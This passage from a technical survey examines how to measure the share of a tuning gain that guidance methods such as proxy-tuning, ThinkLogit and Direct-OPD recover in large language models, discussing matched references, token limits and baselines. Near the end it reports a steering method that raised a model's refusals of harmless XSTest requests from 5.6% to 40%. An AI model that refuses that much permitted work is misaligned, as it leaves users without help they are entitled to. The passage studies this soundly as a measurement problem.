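1. It started from the same weights as the base model. Otherwise the gap includes differences in pretraining or earlier tuning.
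2. Its developers used the same data and the same recipe as for the guide. A guide trained to write long solutions needs a reference trained to write them too.
3. They put comparable effort into tuning it.
4. It takes the test under the same settings as the other models, including the limit on output length.

Tuning a small model and a large one with comparable effort can require different settings. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports how the Chinese company DeepSeek tuned six models of different sizes on the same 800,000 examples. Each model went through the examples two or three times, but the initial learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 0.0001 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.00006 for the 32-billion-parameter model. For tuning on examples, a reasonable standard is the same examples, about the same number of passes, and a learning rate suited to each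 size. Reinforcement learning has no such obvious standard, because equal numbers of training steps take far more compute on a large model.

### ThinkLogit and its two references

Zhang and colleagues' reasoning experiment with their ThinkLogit method shows how much the choice of tuned reference matters. The base model is Qwen2.5-32B, and the guide is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of DeepSeek's six distilled models. The untuned guide is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the guidance strength is 1.

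The six benchmarks cover mathematics, science and programming. AIME is an American competition with 30 problems a year, AMC23 is an easier competition, and MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in MATH-500. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions, and the LiveCodeBench subset has 200 programming problems. Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 0.6, with at most 8,192 tokens per answer, and the score is the average share of correct answers.

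Zhang and colleagues compare the guided model with two tuned 32-billion-parameter models: s1.1-32B, tuned on 1,000 examples, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek tuned on 800,000. The scores below come from the paper, and the fractions for single benchmarks are recomputed from those scores.

| Benchmark | Base model | Guide | Guided model | s1.1-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Recovery against s1.1 | Recovery against R1-Distill |
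|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 45.8 | 43% | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 35.0 | 64% | 41% |
| AMC23 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 76.9 | 39% | 25% |
| MATH level 5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 39% | 38% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 33% | 26% |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 58.0 | 75.4 | 60% | 21% |
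| Mean score | 35.0 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 60.2 | 45% | 30% |

The guided model gained 7.5 points on average, which is 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B and 30% of the gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The paper reports both figures. The choice of reference hardly matters on MATH level 5, where the two references score almost the same, but on LiveCodeBench it changes the recovered share of the gap from 60% to 21%.

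R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the matched reference because DeepSeek made it by tuning Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in this experiment, on the same 800,000 examples as the guide, using only supervised training. The examples for s1.1 also came from DeepSeek-R1, the large reasoning model that wrote DeepSeek's tuning data, but s1.1 was tuned on 800 times fewer of them. It may also have started from a different model, since Zhang and colleagues mention that the s1 team worked with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been tuned. The figure to quote for ThinkLogit is therefore the 30% measured against R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

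The guide's mean score is below the base model's, so the guide-alone fraction is −7% against the matched reference. Almost none of the 30% recovery can come from the guide's own ability on the tests, whereas much of the recovery in the Llama 2 instruction-following experiment could.

One mismatch remains, because both small models had extra pretraining in mathematics that Qwen2.5-32B lacked. Subtracting one small model from the other should cancel most of the effect, but the tuning may have worked differently on a model already specialized in mathematics.

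Zhang and colleagues also tested a retrained guide. They collected answers from the base model and the guide to the same problems, paired a correct answer from one model with an incorrect answer from the other, and trained the guide on 10,000 such pairs to prefer the correct one. With this guide, the recomputed recovery is 34% against R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. That model is no longer an exactly matched reference because it never had the preference training. A strict comparison would give the large model a round of preference training too.

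### The output limit

Reasoning models write long answers, and a model that reaches the token limit before giving its final answer usually gets no credit. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 45.8% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and 72.6% in DeepSeek's own evaluation with a limit of 32,768. The two tests may have differed in other ways, such as the prompts, but the token limit is the most likely reason for most of the 26.8-point difference.

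Replacing only the reference's score would lower the recovery fraction on AIME 2024 from 25% to 14%. That comparison would be unfair because the guided model might also score higher with a longer limit. The guide's score rose from 16.2% to 28.9% between the same two evaluations. If the guided model also gained 12.7 points and the base model gained nothing, the fraction would be 36%. The short limit could therefore have made ThinkLogit look better or worse than it is.

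Output lengths in the first version of the paper give some idea of which models would benefit from a higher token limit. On AIME 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that the base model used 1,103 tokens on average and the guided model 5,977. The base model already had plenty of room. When they replaced its end-of-text token with "Wait", its answers grew to about 8,000 tokens, but its score fell from 8.3% to 7.1%. The guided model's average suggests that many of its answers were cut off. Some of those would have failed even with a higher limit, because the guided model can get stuck repeating the same derivation until it runs out of space.

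Settling the question requires rerunning all the models with a higher limit. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit of 38,912 tokens for each AIME problem. A good rule is to raise the limit until the reference's score stops rising, and to report how many of each model's answers were cut off. If that takes too much compute, the fraction should be reported with the limit, as in "25% at 8,192 tokens".

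### A reference of another size

A 65-billion-parameter Vicuna would probably have scored higher, so this mismatch probably made steering look better. In a hypothetical case where the guide scores 50, the guided model 64 and the smaller reference 70, the guide-zero fraction is 70%. If a reference of the right size scored 75, the fraction would be 56%. The mismatch affects one family in three, so its effect on the reported average of nearly 70% is smaller than in this example.

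Steering the 33-billion-parameter Llama that this Vicuna was fine-tuned from would have avoided the problem, because the steered model and the tuned reference would have been the same size. The result would have covered a smaller base model, but it would have been easier to interpret.

### How well somebody trained the reference

Even a reference with the right size and starting weights can be a poor one. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could tune the large model on the guide's outputs instead of guiding it. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 10,000 correct solutions generated by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its score stayed at 8.3% on AIME 2025 and rose from 57.2% to 61.6% on AMC23. The guided model scored 19.2% on AIME 2025 and 62.2% on AMC23.

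With this model as the reference, steering would have recovered 114% of the gap on AMC23, and there would have been no gap on AIME 2025. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training the large model on the guide's solutions does not make it a better problem solver. That conclusion is fair for this training run, but the run is weak evidence about direct tuning in general, because the same 32-billion-parameter model reached 35.0% on AIME 2025 when DeepSeek tuned it on 800,000 examples. The answers from Zhang and colleagues' trained model also stayed short, averaging 1,535 tokens, which suggests that it had hardly learned to write long solutions.

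The experiment also shows that "the same data as the guide" has to mean the data the guide learned from, not solutions the guide wrote. Those solutions contain the guide's weaknesses, and here they came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model instead of DeepSeek-R1.

The tuning method can matter as much as the amount of data. DeepSeek also tuned Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. This version scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the version tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Both are serious attempts at tuning. If the base model scores 14.6%, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, a guided model at 45% would recover 94% of the gap to the reinforcement learning version and 52% of the gap to the version tuned on R1's answers.

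Which of these references is right depends on how the guide was trained. Zhang and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-32B with a small model trained with reinforcement learning on a single problem. This raised the large model's score from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 11.2% on AIME 2025. Measured against R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the recovery would be about 10%, but that number would mostly reflect the difference between training on one problem and training on 800,000 examples. No large model with the same tuning was available, and the paper sensibly reports only the gains in percentage points.

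### References that tuning has harmed

Developers usually tune a model in several stages, and a later stage can undo part of what an earlier one achieved. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B after each of its last three tuning stages. The first used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the second taught the model to answer with or without a long written solution, and the third used reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks.

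| Test, with long solutions switched on | After reasoning stage | After mode-switching stage | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |

The finished model follows instructions much better but is slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming. Yang and colleagues suspect that the broader training weakened its specialized abilities, and they accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

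For a guide trained only on reasoning, the matched reference is the large model after the reasoning stage. Using the finished model instead shrinks the tuning gap on AIME 2024 by 2.4 points. A change of that size would barely affect the recovered fraction if the gap were 50 points, but would almost double it if the gap were five. Small gaps are common on knowledge tests because pretrained models often already do well on them.

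If the reference scores below the guide, tuning may have caused this kind of harm. The reference scored below the guide on open-ended TruthfulQA, where the recovery fraction was 121%. Differences in prompts or test noise could also cause this, so a low reference score is a reason to look further but does not prove that tuning did damage.

### Guides distilled from larger models

So far the guide has been a small model that somebody could have tuned without using a large one. But many of the best small models are made by distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher.

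In the Qwen3 family, the dense models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters came from distillation, as did a 30-billion-parameter model that uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token. These student models first trained on answers generated by larger models. Then they generated their own answers, and training moved their logits towards those that a teacher produced for the same text. The teacher was either Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both of which had gone through the full sequence of tuning stages. The later *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that also process images, and *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) distils a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

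If a researcher steers the untuned Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-1.7B and uses the tuned Qwen3-32B as the reference, the reference has the right starting weights, but its tuning recipe differs from the guide's. The reference may also have been the guide's teacher. In that case, training moved the guide's predictions towards those of the reference, which would account for part of a high recovery fraction. A high fraction would also be weak evidence that steering can replace tuning a large model, since producing the guide required a tuned large model.

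Distillation also produces a better guide than tuning a small model on its own. Yang and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first phase of distillation and continued training it in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. Learning from the teacher's logits raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, which do not appear to include training the teacher. A recovery fraction measured with the distilled guide would probably overstate what a user could recover with a guide trained without a teacher.

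Distilled guides can still be used. In the ThinkLogit experiment, the guide and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B both learned from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and from the same examples, so the comparison is fair. Within Qwen3, the closest equivalent is to steer the untuned 14-billion-parameter model and use its distilled version as the reference. A paper should always name the guide's teacher. If the teacher is the reference itself, or a larger model that the reference never learned from, the paper should not present the recovered fraction as the result of tuning at small scale.

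### When tuning the small model works better

The matched reference is a standard for comparison and may not be the best model a given tuning method can produce. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a case where training a small model and transferring the change to the large one worked better than training the large model directly.

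Direct-OPD uses the same implicit reward as emulated fine-tuning, computed here by comparing a small model before and after reinforcement learning. It trains the large model with this reward, and the large model then runs without the small one. During training, the large model writes a text. Among its most likely tokens at each position, the method raises the probability of those that reinforcement learning made more likely in the small model and lowers the probability of the others. A KL penalty keeps the large model near its starting point. In the idealized version, the trained model follows the whole-reply rule of emulated fine-tuning.

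Feng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-1.5B and saved checkpoints after 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 steps. They transferred the change at each checkpoint to R1-Distill-7B, and also ran reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-7B directly. For the same number of steps, the transfer produced a model that did better on AIME 2025 than direct training did. The transfer also took less compute. On 32 A100 GPUs, 1,500 steps took about 160 hours for the small model and about 320 hours for the larger one, and the transfer added about four hours on eight GPUs.

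A recovery fraction that used the directly trained model as its reference would therefore have exceeded 100%, even though that model had the right starting weights, the same kind of training and the same number of steps. Feng and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning being more stable on a small model and finding a useful direction of change with less compute, so that the large model can then follow that direction without discovering it.

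The result depends on transferring the change that tuning made to the small model. In another experiment, the larger model, R1-Distill-7B, started at 56.7% on AIME 2024, and the small model scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Training the larger model to imitate the small one lowered its score to about 50%, while training it on the change that reinforcement learning made to the small model raised it to 63.1%.

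The comparison has several limits. Equal steps are only one measure of equal effort, and the directly trained model might have caught up with more steps or better settings. The transfer is also an additional round of training for the large model. Feng and colleagues compared output lengths and KL penalties by their AIME scores, so the transfer may have been partly tuned to the test. In a second comparison, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the transfer and direct training both reached 63.5% on AIME 2025, which would be 100% recovery. Because Direct-OPD changes the large model's weights, its success does not guarantee that steering with the same pair would work as well.

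### Fractions above 100%

When a guided model beats its reference, the first thing to check is whether the reference was weak. Zhang and colleagues replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter guide with a 7-billion-parameter one from the same DeepSeek series, and the guided model scored 35.8% on AIME 2024. With the same steering, the recomputed recovery is 116% when the reference is s1.1-32B and 68% when it is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

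The guide may also have had tuning that the reference lacked. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was already tuned, as the base model. The guide was DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that had gone through further reinforcement learning. Steering raised the large model's score from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. On the main experiment's scale, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B counts as 100%, the steered scores are 105% and 111%. They exceed 100% because the steered system combines the effects of two rounds of tuning, while the reference had only one. DeepSeek had noted that reinforcement learning could improve its distilled models substantially.

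Chance can produce the same result, especially on AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. An output limit can too, if it cuts off the reference more often than the guided model.

If none of these explains it, the guided model may really be better than the matched reference. Direct tuning can make a large model lose some of its abilities, as it did with Qwen3-32B, and a small model's offset might leave them intact. Feng and colleagues' result suggests that the small model can also learn better than the large one. Each explanation needs its own test, for example training the reference for longer to see whether it matches the guided model.

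Even a genuine recovery of 120% does not show that steering beats tuning in general, because a better recipe or more data might raise the tuned reference above the guided model. It also does not show that the method imitates tuning unusually well. If the goal is to reproduce the result of direct tuning, a score that is 20% of the gap above the reference is as far off as one that is 20% below it. Averaging such values with lower ones is therefore a mistake, because the overshoots would offset the shortfalls.

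### The case for ready-made references

Training a matched reference takes a lot of compute, and researchers usually steer a large model to avoid that training. Zhang and colleagues estimate that tuning all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model takes eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas their guided model runs on two GPUs with 46 gigabytes each. If every paper on steering had to tune its own large model, few groups could do this research, and nobody could do it for the largest models.

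A released model is also what many users would otherwise choose. Before deciding to run three models together, they want to know how the result compares with the best tuned model they can download, whatever its training data. The developers of a released model also wanted it to do well, whereas researchers who train their own reference have little reason to spend weeks improving it, since a weak one makes their method look good.

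If the reference is a released model, outsiders may not know how it was trained, and its developers may have tuned it for something quite different from the guide's task. A recovery fraction of 60% could then mean either that steering loses 40% of the benefit of tuning or that the reference had better data, and no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two.

A family of models tuned at several sizes with one recipe avoids most of this conflict. DeepSeek's distilled models are the clearest example because the company published the starting weights, the number of examples and the learning rates. Researchers who can choose their guide should take it from such a family and use a larger member as the reference. If the guide has no such relative, they can run a smaller experiment in which they tune a mid-sized model the same way as the guide and use the guide to steer the untuned version. They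 can then report the fraction of the gap recovered separately from the comparison with the ready-made model.

A paper should use the name "recovery fraction" only if its reference passes the matched-reference test, or fails it only in ways the paper states next to the number. For other released models, it is enough to report the plain scores, as in "The guided model scores 42.5% and the best available tuned model 60.2%." Reporting them this way avoids implying that the difference is what steering failed to transfer.

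## What to report when no tuned large model exists

The recovery fraction requires the large model's score after direct tuning, which is often unavailable. The most common reason is that the weights are private. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) notes that outsiders can send prompts to models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro but cannot update their weights. Even methods that train only a small set of added weights need access to the model's internal computations. With an open model, direct tuning may cost too much, or the guide's developers may not have published their tuning recipe. The guide may also come from another model family, so probably nobody has tuned the base model in the same way.

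Researchers developing a method for closed models can avoid this problem by testing it on open models first. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) treats Llama 2 13B, Qwen3-14B and other open models as if their weights were private, then tunes them directly for comparison. This gives a measured recovery fraction, but only for the open models tested.

### A second round of tuning on AlpacaEval 2.0

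Zhou and colleagues tested weak-to-strong search with two ready-made guides, Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B. The method samples continuations from the large model and keeps those the small pair scores highest. The guides' developers had trained them first on example replies and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Zhou and colleagues used the version of each guide from before the second stage as the untuned guide, so the small pair's log-ratio reflects only that stage. They left out direct tuning of the large models because they considered it nearly impossible to reproduce how the guides were trained. They included direct tuning in their GPT-2 experiments, where they had trained the guides themselves.

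AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 requests. GPT-4 Turbo compares each reply with one of its own, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for reply length. With the Zephyr guide, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 34.4% to 37.9%. It scored 36.6% with best-of-4, in which the large model writes four complete replies and the same small pair picks one. It scored 34.9% with unguided beam search, which keeps the partial replies to which the large model assigns the highest probability. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closed model, rose from 16.0% to 20.1% with the guide, compared with 19.6% for best-of-4.

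These large models had already gone through instruction tuning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct is the base model here, so the missing reference is that model after a further round of preference training on Zephyr's data. Nobody knows how much that round would add. It might be less than 3.5 points, since Meta had already tuned the model to follow instructions and match people's preferences. The gain also can't be compared with the 84 points that proxy-tuning added to an untuned Llama 2 70B on AlpacaFarm, because most of those points came from getting the model to answer requests at all.

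Emulated fine-tuning hardly worked on Llama 2 70B Chat. Even at the best of four guidance strengths, the model's score fell from 16.2% to 15.5% with the Zephyr guide and rose only to 16.6% with the Tulu guide. A high recovery fraction on a pretrained model is therefore poor evidence that the same arithmetic will improve an already tuned model.

### GPT-3.5 and questions about the news

Liu and colleagues used proxy-tuning to try to update the knowledge of a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. They tested it on 3,531 multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, which is based on news sites. The questions dated from June 2022 to December 2023.

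OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written reply, so Liu and colleagues could steer only one token. They added the offset to the log probabilities of the four answer letters and chose the letter with the highest result. They excluded the 1.8% of questions for which none of the four letters was among the five tokens.

To make the guide, Liu and colleagues retrieved ten articles for each test question through Google and continued training Llama 2 7B on them. The small model's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 37.2%, and with its guidance GPT-3.5's rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. GPT-3.5's gain is notable because the guide was much weaker. But the researchers call the guide an "oracle" because they had trained it only on articles relevant to the test. A guide trained on ordinary recent web text would probably help less. The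 experiment also provides little evidence about steering longer answers, where an early change affects everything that follows.

The missing reference is GPT-3.5 trained on the same articles. The experiment also did not test GPT-3.5 with the articles in the prompt, which a user would be more likely to do.

### Guides from other model families

In their 2025 byte-level experiment, Hayase and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo 2 1B. Arithmetic accuracy on GSM8K improved, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, while the guide alone scored 35.2%. The AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 0.9% to 33.5%, the same as the guide alone.

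They do not report a tuned Llama. Meta's own tuned version would not be a matched reference, because Meta used a different recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo 2. But the institute also tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a recipe closely related to OLMo 2's and released it as Tülu 3, which is a close match. Searching for such a model is worthwhile before concluding that no reference exists.

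Cross-family guidance can also lower a base model's scores. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested pairs from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using a simpler method than adding an offset. The guide supplies the next token whenever the base model's top choice has a probability below 40%. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 58% to 48% with a Qwen guide and to 45% with a Gemma guide. The same guides raised its GSM8K score from 11% to 27% and 59%, respectively.

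Gan and colleagues also give the score of a separately tuned Llama, 87% on GSM8K, and treat it as an upper bound. The score is useful to someone choosing a model to download, but Meta's tuned Llama is not a matched reference for a guide from Google or Alibaba.

### The same results, measured four ways

The table shows several of these results in points, with gains and ratios recomputed from the published scores. The last column is the base model's gain divided by the guide's gain from tuning.

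| Base model, guide and test | Base model | Guide | Guided model | Gain over base | Gain over the better of the two | Gain over best-of-N | Gain relative to guide's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 34.4 | 13.2 | 37.9 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 62% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Tulu, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 39.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1,086% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 72% |
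| Llama 2 7B Chat, Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 63% |
| GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 54.2 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | not tested | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 1B, GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 | 21.3 | 21.3 | not tested | unknown |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 1B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 32.6 | 0.0 | not tested | unknown |

### Absolute gain with an interval

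The gain in points is the easiest number to interpret. With an interval, it shows whether steering changed the score by more than chance would. Zhou and colleagues give no intervals for their win rates. A rough calculation that treats the two scores as independent gives an interval of ±4.7 points around Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 3.5-point gain. The interval should probably be narrower, because both systems answered the same requests. All ten combinations of five large models and two guides gained between 2.9 and 4.7 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although they shared one judge and one set of requests.

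A paired test, which compares answers question by question, can give a much smaller p-value than a test that treats the two scores as independent. Liu and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for the gain on RealtimeQA. Treating the scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05, so they must have used a paired test.

Gains measured on small test sets can disappear on the full set. Gan and colleagues also propose a method, BlendIn, that averages the two models' probabilities instead of taking the guide's token. On 100 GSM8K questions, it raised the score of Llama with a Qwen guide from 27% to 31%. On the full test set, both methods scored 29%, with an interval of ±2.4 points. Reporting relative gains makes small differences look larger. An improvement listed as 33% on XSTest, a safety benchmark, was a rise from 3% to 4%, or one prompt in a hundred. On the full set, the corresponding scores were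 52% and 54%. A random sample would rarely differ that much from the full set, so the two tests must have differed in more than size.

An error in measuring the base score also changes the absolute gain by the same amount. Gan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B scores 11% on GSM8K, but Hayase and colleagues measured 55.3% with five solved examples in the prompt. Using the higher base score would reduce the Gemma guide's gain from 48 points to about four.

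Finally, a gain on one test may come with a loss on another. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used a small tuned Qwen model to make models from other families refuse harmful requests. They translated the guide's likely tokens into the large model's vocabulary and mixed the two models' probabilities for the first few tokens of the reply. Llama 3.1 8B then refused 94.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, up from 17.5%. But it also refused 40.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 5.6%. The AdvBench result alone would look like near-perfect safety tuning, although a model that refused every request would score even higher.

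### Gain over the better of guide and base

Subtracting the higher of the two single-model scores from the combined score shows whether combining the models is worthwhile. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B gained 32.6 points from the OLMo guide, but the guide alone would have scored just as well with less compute. Most of Llama 2 7B Chat's gain also disappears when it is measured from the Zephyr guide's own score.

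This substitute is the closest to a user's decision, but it does not show what share of the benefit of direct tuning the method recovers. A gain of three points might be nearly all that direct tuning could achieve, or a tenth of it. The gain can also look large because both models are very weak. On MMLU, the better of the two scored only 35.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The base model's prompt contained no solved examples, so some of the 24-point gain over the guide may reflect knowledge that a better prompt would have brought out of Llama.

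### Gain over an equal-cost baseline

Steering takes extra computation, which often helps by itself. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave best-of-N as many samples from the large model as their search used. With the Zephyr guide, best-of-4 accounts for 3.6 of the 4.1 points that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct gained, but with the Tulu guide it accounts for only 1.5 of the 4.7 points that Llama-3-70B-Instruct gained.

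Best-of-N also uses the guide, so comparing against it measures only the benefit of searching during generation. Measuring the benefit of the guide itself requires a baseline without one, such as beam search. Beam search raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score by only 0.5 points, but it is a weak baseline because it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by a point.

Another control is to keep the procedure but replace the tuned guide with its untuned version. When Chawla and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, the model still refused roughly 25% to 52% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark. The tuned guide raised the refusal rate by about 25 points. The rest of the method, which generates three replies and has another model choose the safest, thus produced much of the improvement.

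Simple baselines are worth reporting even when they use less computation than the guided model. When every reply started with the same text, Llama refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests, slightly more than the guided model did, with a similar rate of unnecessary refusals. Prompt optimization is an obvious baseline for closed models, and *ExecTune* (2026) lists several methods that improve a prompt by trial and error without access to the weights.

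Some interfaces also let users add a fixed number to each token's logit. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learn these numbers from sampled answers and their rewards, without a guide. They show that a fixed correction is optimal only if the ideal correction is the same after every piece of text, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the softmax. In their experiments on open models, the method improved results on mathematical and reasoning benchmarks. As a baseline, it would show how much of a guide's effect comes from habits, such as formatting and stopping, that depend little on context.

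An advantage over a baseline with equal resources applies only to the baseline the researchers chose. They should say what they held equal, because a baseline of four samples from the large model, one with the same running time and one with the same dollar cost can lead to different comparisons.

### Gain relative to the guide's own tuning gain

The untuned guide's score allows another ratio:

transfer ratio = (guided model's score − base model's score) / (guide's score − untuned guide's score)

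On RealtimeQA, tuning raised the guide's score by 8.8 points and steering raised GPT-3.5's by 2.3, a ratio of 26%. The ratio can help show whether a larger change in the guide leads to a larger change in the base model. It is not a recovery fraction, because the guide's gain doesn't estimate what the large model would gain from tuning. The large model may already know the answers, or it may learn far more than the guide from the same data.

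The ratio also becomes unstable when tuning barely changes the guide's score. Preference training raised the Tulu guide's length-adjusted win rate from 9.03% to 9.46%, so the 4.7-point gain of Llama-3-70B-Instruct is 1,086% of the guide's gain. Without the length adjustment, the ratio in the same experiment is 281%.

A 2026 experiment that used training shows the same problem with a larger denominator. Feng and colleagues used Direct-OPD to transfer the changes in two small pairs to Qwen3-1.7B, which gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 from one pair and 10.7 from the other. But reinforcement learning had raised the first small model by 22.8 points and the second by 10.7, so the recomputed ratios are 44% and 100%. The ratios differ this much mainly because one small model started from a much lower score. A paper that uses the ratio should therefore report both gains. Hayase and colleagues do not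 list scores for the untuned OLMo model, so readers cannot calculate the ratio for their experiment.

### Tuning a mid-sized model

Researchers who tune a smaller model from the same family can also use it to estimate the missing score. They can test this method on Llama 2 by treating the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's score as unknown and estimating it from the scores of the tuned 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

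One way to estimate the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's score is to assume that steering recovers the same fraction of the gap at that size as at 13 billion parameters. On GSM, the guided 13-billion-parameter model recovered 77% of the gap to the chat version. The guided 70-billion-parameter model gained 22.4 points, so the full gap would be 22.4 / 0.77, or about 29 points, and the tuned score would be 38.8%. The other way uses no steering results. It plots the two small tuned models' scores against the logarithm of their size and extends a straight line through them to 70 billion parameters. The estimates below are recomputed from Liu and colleagues' results.

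| Test and type of tuning | Estimate from the 13B recovery fraction | Estimate from the size trend | Actual tuned 70B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, chat | 92.0 | 100.4 | 90.4 |
| GSM, chat | 38.8 | 58.0 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice, chat | 63.0 | 77.1 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA, task-specific | 66.0 | 69.6 | 63.1 |
| GSM, task-specific | 62.3 | 79.3 | 67.9 |
| CodexEval, programming | 74.2 | 105.0 | 89.2 |

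The estimate from the recovery fraction is within 3 points of the actual score on AlpacaFarm and TriviaQA but 5 to 15 points too low on the other tests. The estimate from the size trend is always too high and twice exceeds 100%, because scores level off near the maximum. More model sizes and a curve that flattens near the maximum would help, but the large model would still lie outside the range of the data.

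Using the first estimate to compute a recovery fraction is also circular. The estimate assumes that the fraction is the same at both sizes, so the calculation can only return the mid-sized model's fraction and can't show how recovery changes with the size of the base model. On GSM, it would give 77% for the 70-billion-parameter model, whose actual fraction was 53%.

The mid-sized experiment is still the best evidence of how much of a tuning gap the guide can recover, provided that the result is labelled with the model size it applies to, as in "77% at 13 billion parameters; no reference at 70 billion". This experiment isn't possible for a closed model with no open relative, such as GPT-3.5.

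### What to print

The main result for the large model should be the guided model's gain over the guide or the base model, whichever scores higher, with the base model using its best prompt. The report should give this gain in points, with an interval that accounts for the models answering the same questions. It should also include the raw scores of the base model, the guide before and after tuning, the guided model, and at least one baseline that uses similar computation without a guide. If a large model with matching tuning becomes available later, readers can use these scores to calculate the recovery fraction, as long as they test the new model on the same questions and under the same settings.

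## Setting the guidance strength and the computing budget

The guided model's score depends on settings that researchers choose. In proxy-tuning, the main one is the guidance strength α, which multiplies the offset. In weak-to-strong search, researchers instead choose how many continuations the base model generates and how often the small models compare them. These choices can change a recovery fraction by tens of percentage points.

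### What α does

At α = 0 there is no offset, so the guided model is the base model. At α = 1 the rule is plain proxy-tuning. In the earlier two-token example of the offset, the second token's probability is 27% at α = 0, 50% at 0.5, 73% at 1 and 95% at 2. The guide gives that token 88%, so at any strength above 1.5 the guided model gives it a higher probability than the guide does.

At very high strengths, the base model's logits have little effect, and the most likely token is the one whose probability tuning raised by the largest factor, which may not be the guide's own most likely token. Suppose tuning the small model raised a common word from 50% to 90% (a factor of 1.8) and a rare word from 0.01% to 1% (a factor of 100). If the base model gives the two words 50% and 0.1%, the common word is nine times as likely as the rare one at α = 1. At α = 2, the rare word is about six times as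 likely as the common one, even though the guide gives it a probability of only 1%.

In the derivation from reward maximization, only α = 1 gives the large model the same KL penalty as the guide, so it is the natural default for imitating direct tuning. But the offset is only an estimate of what tuning would do to the large model, so another value may score better. Published defaults differ, with *DExperts* using 2 and *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* using 0.8 on every dataset.

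### ProxyThinker and the best of 15 strengths

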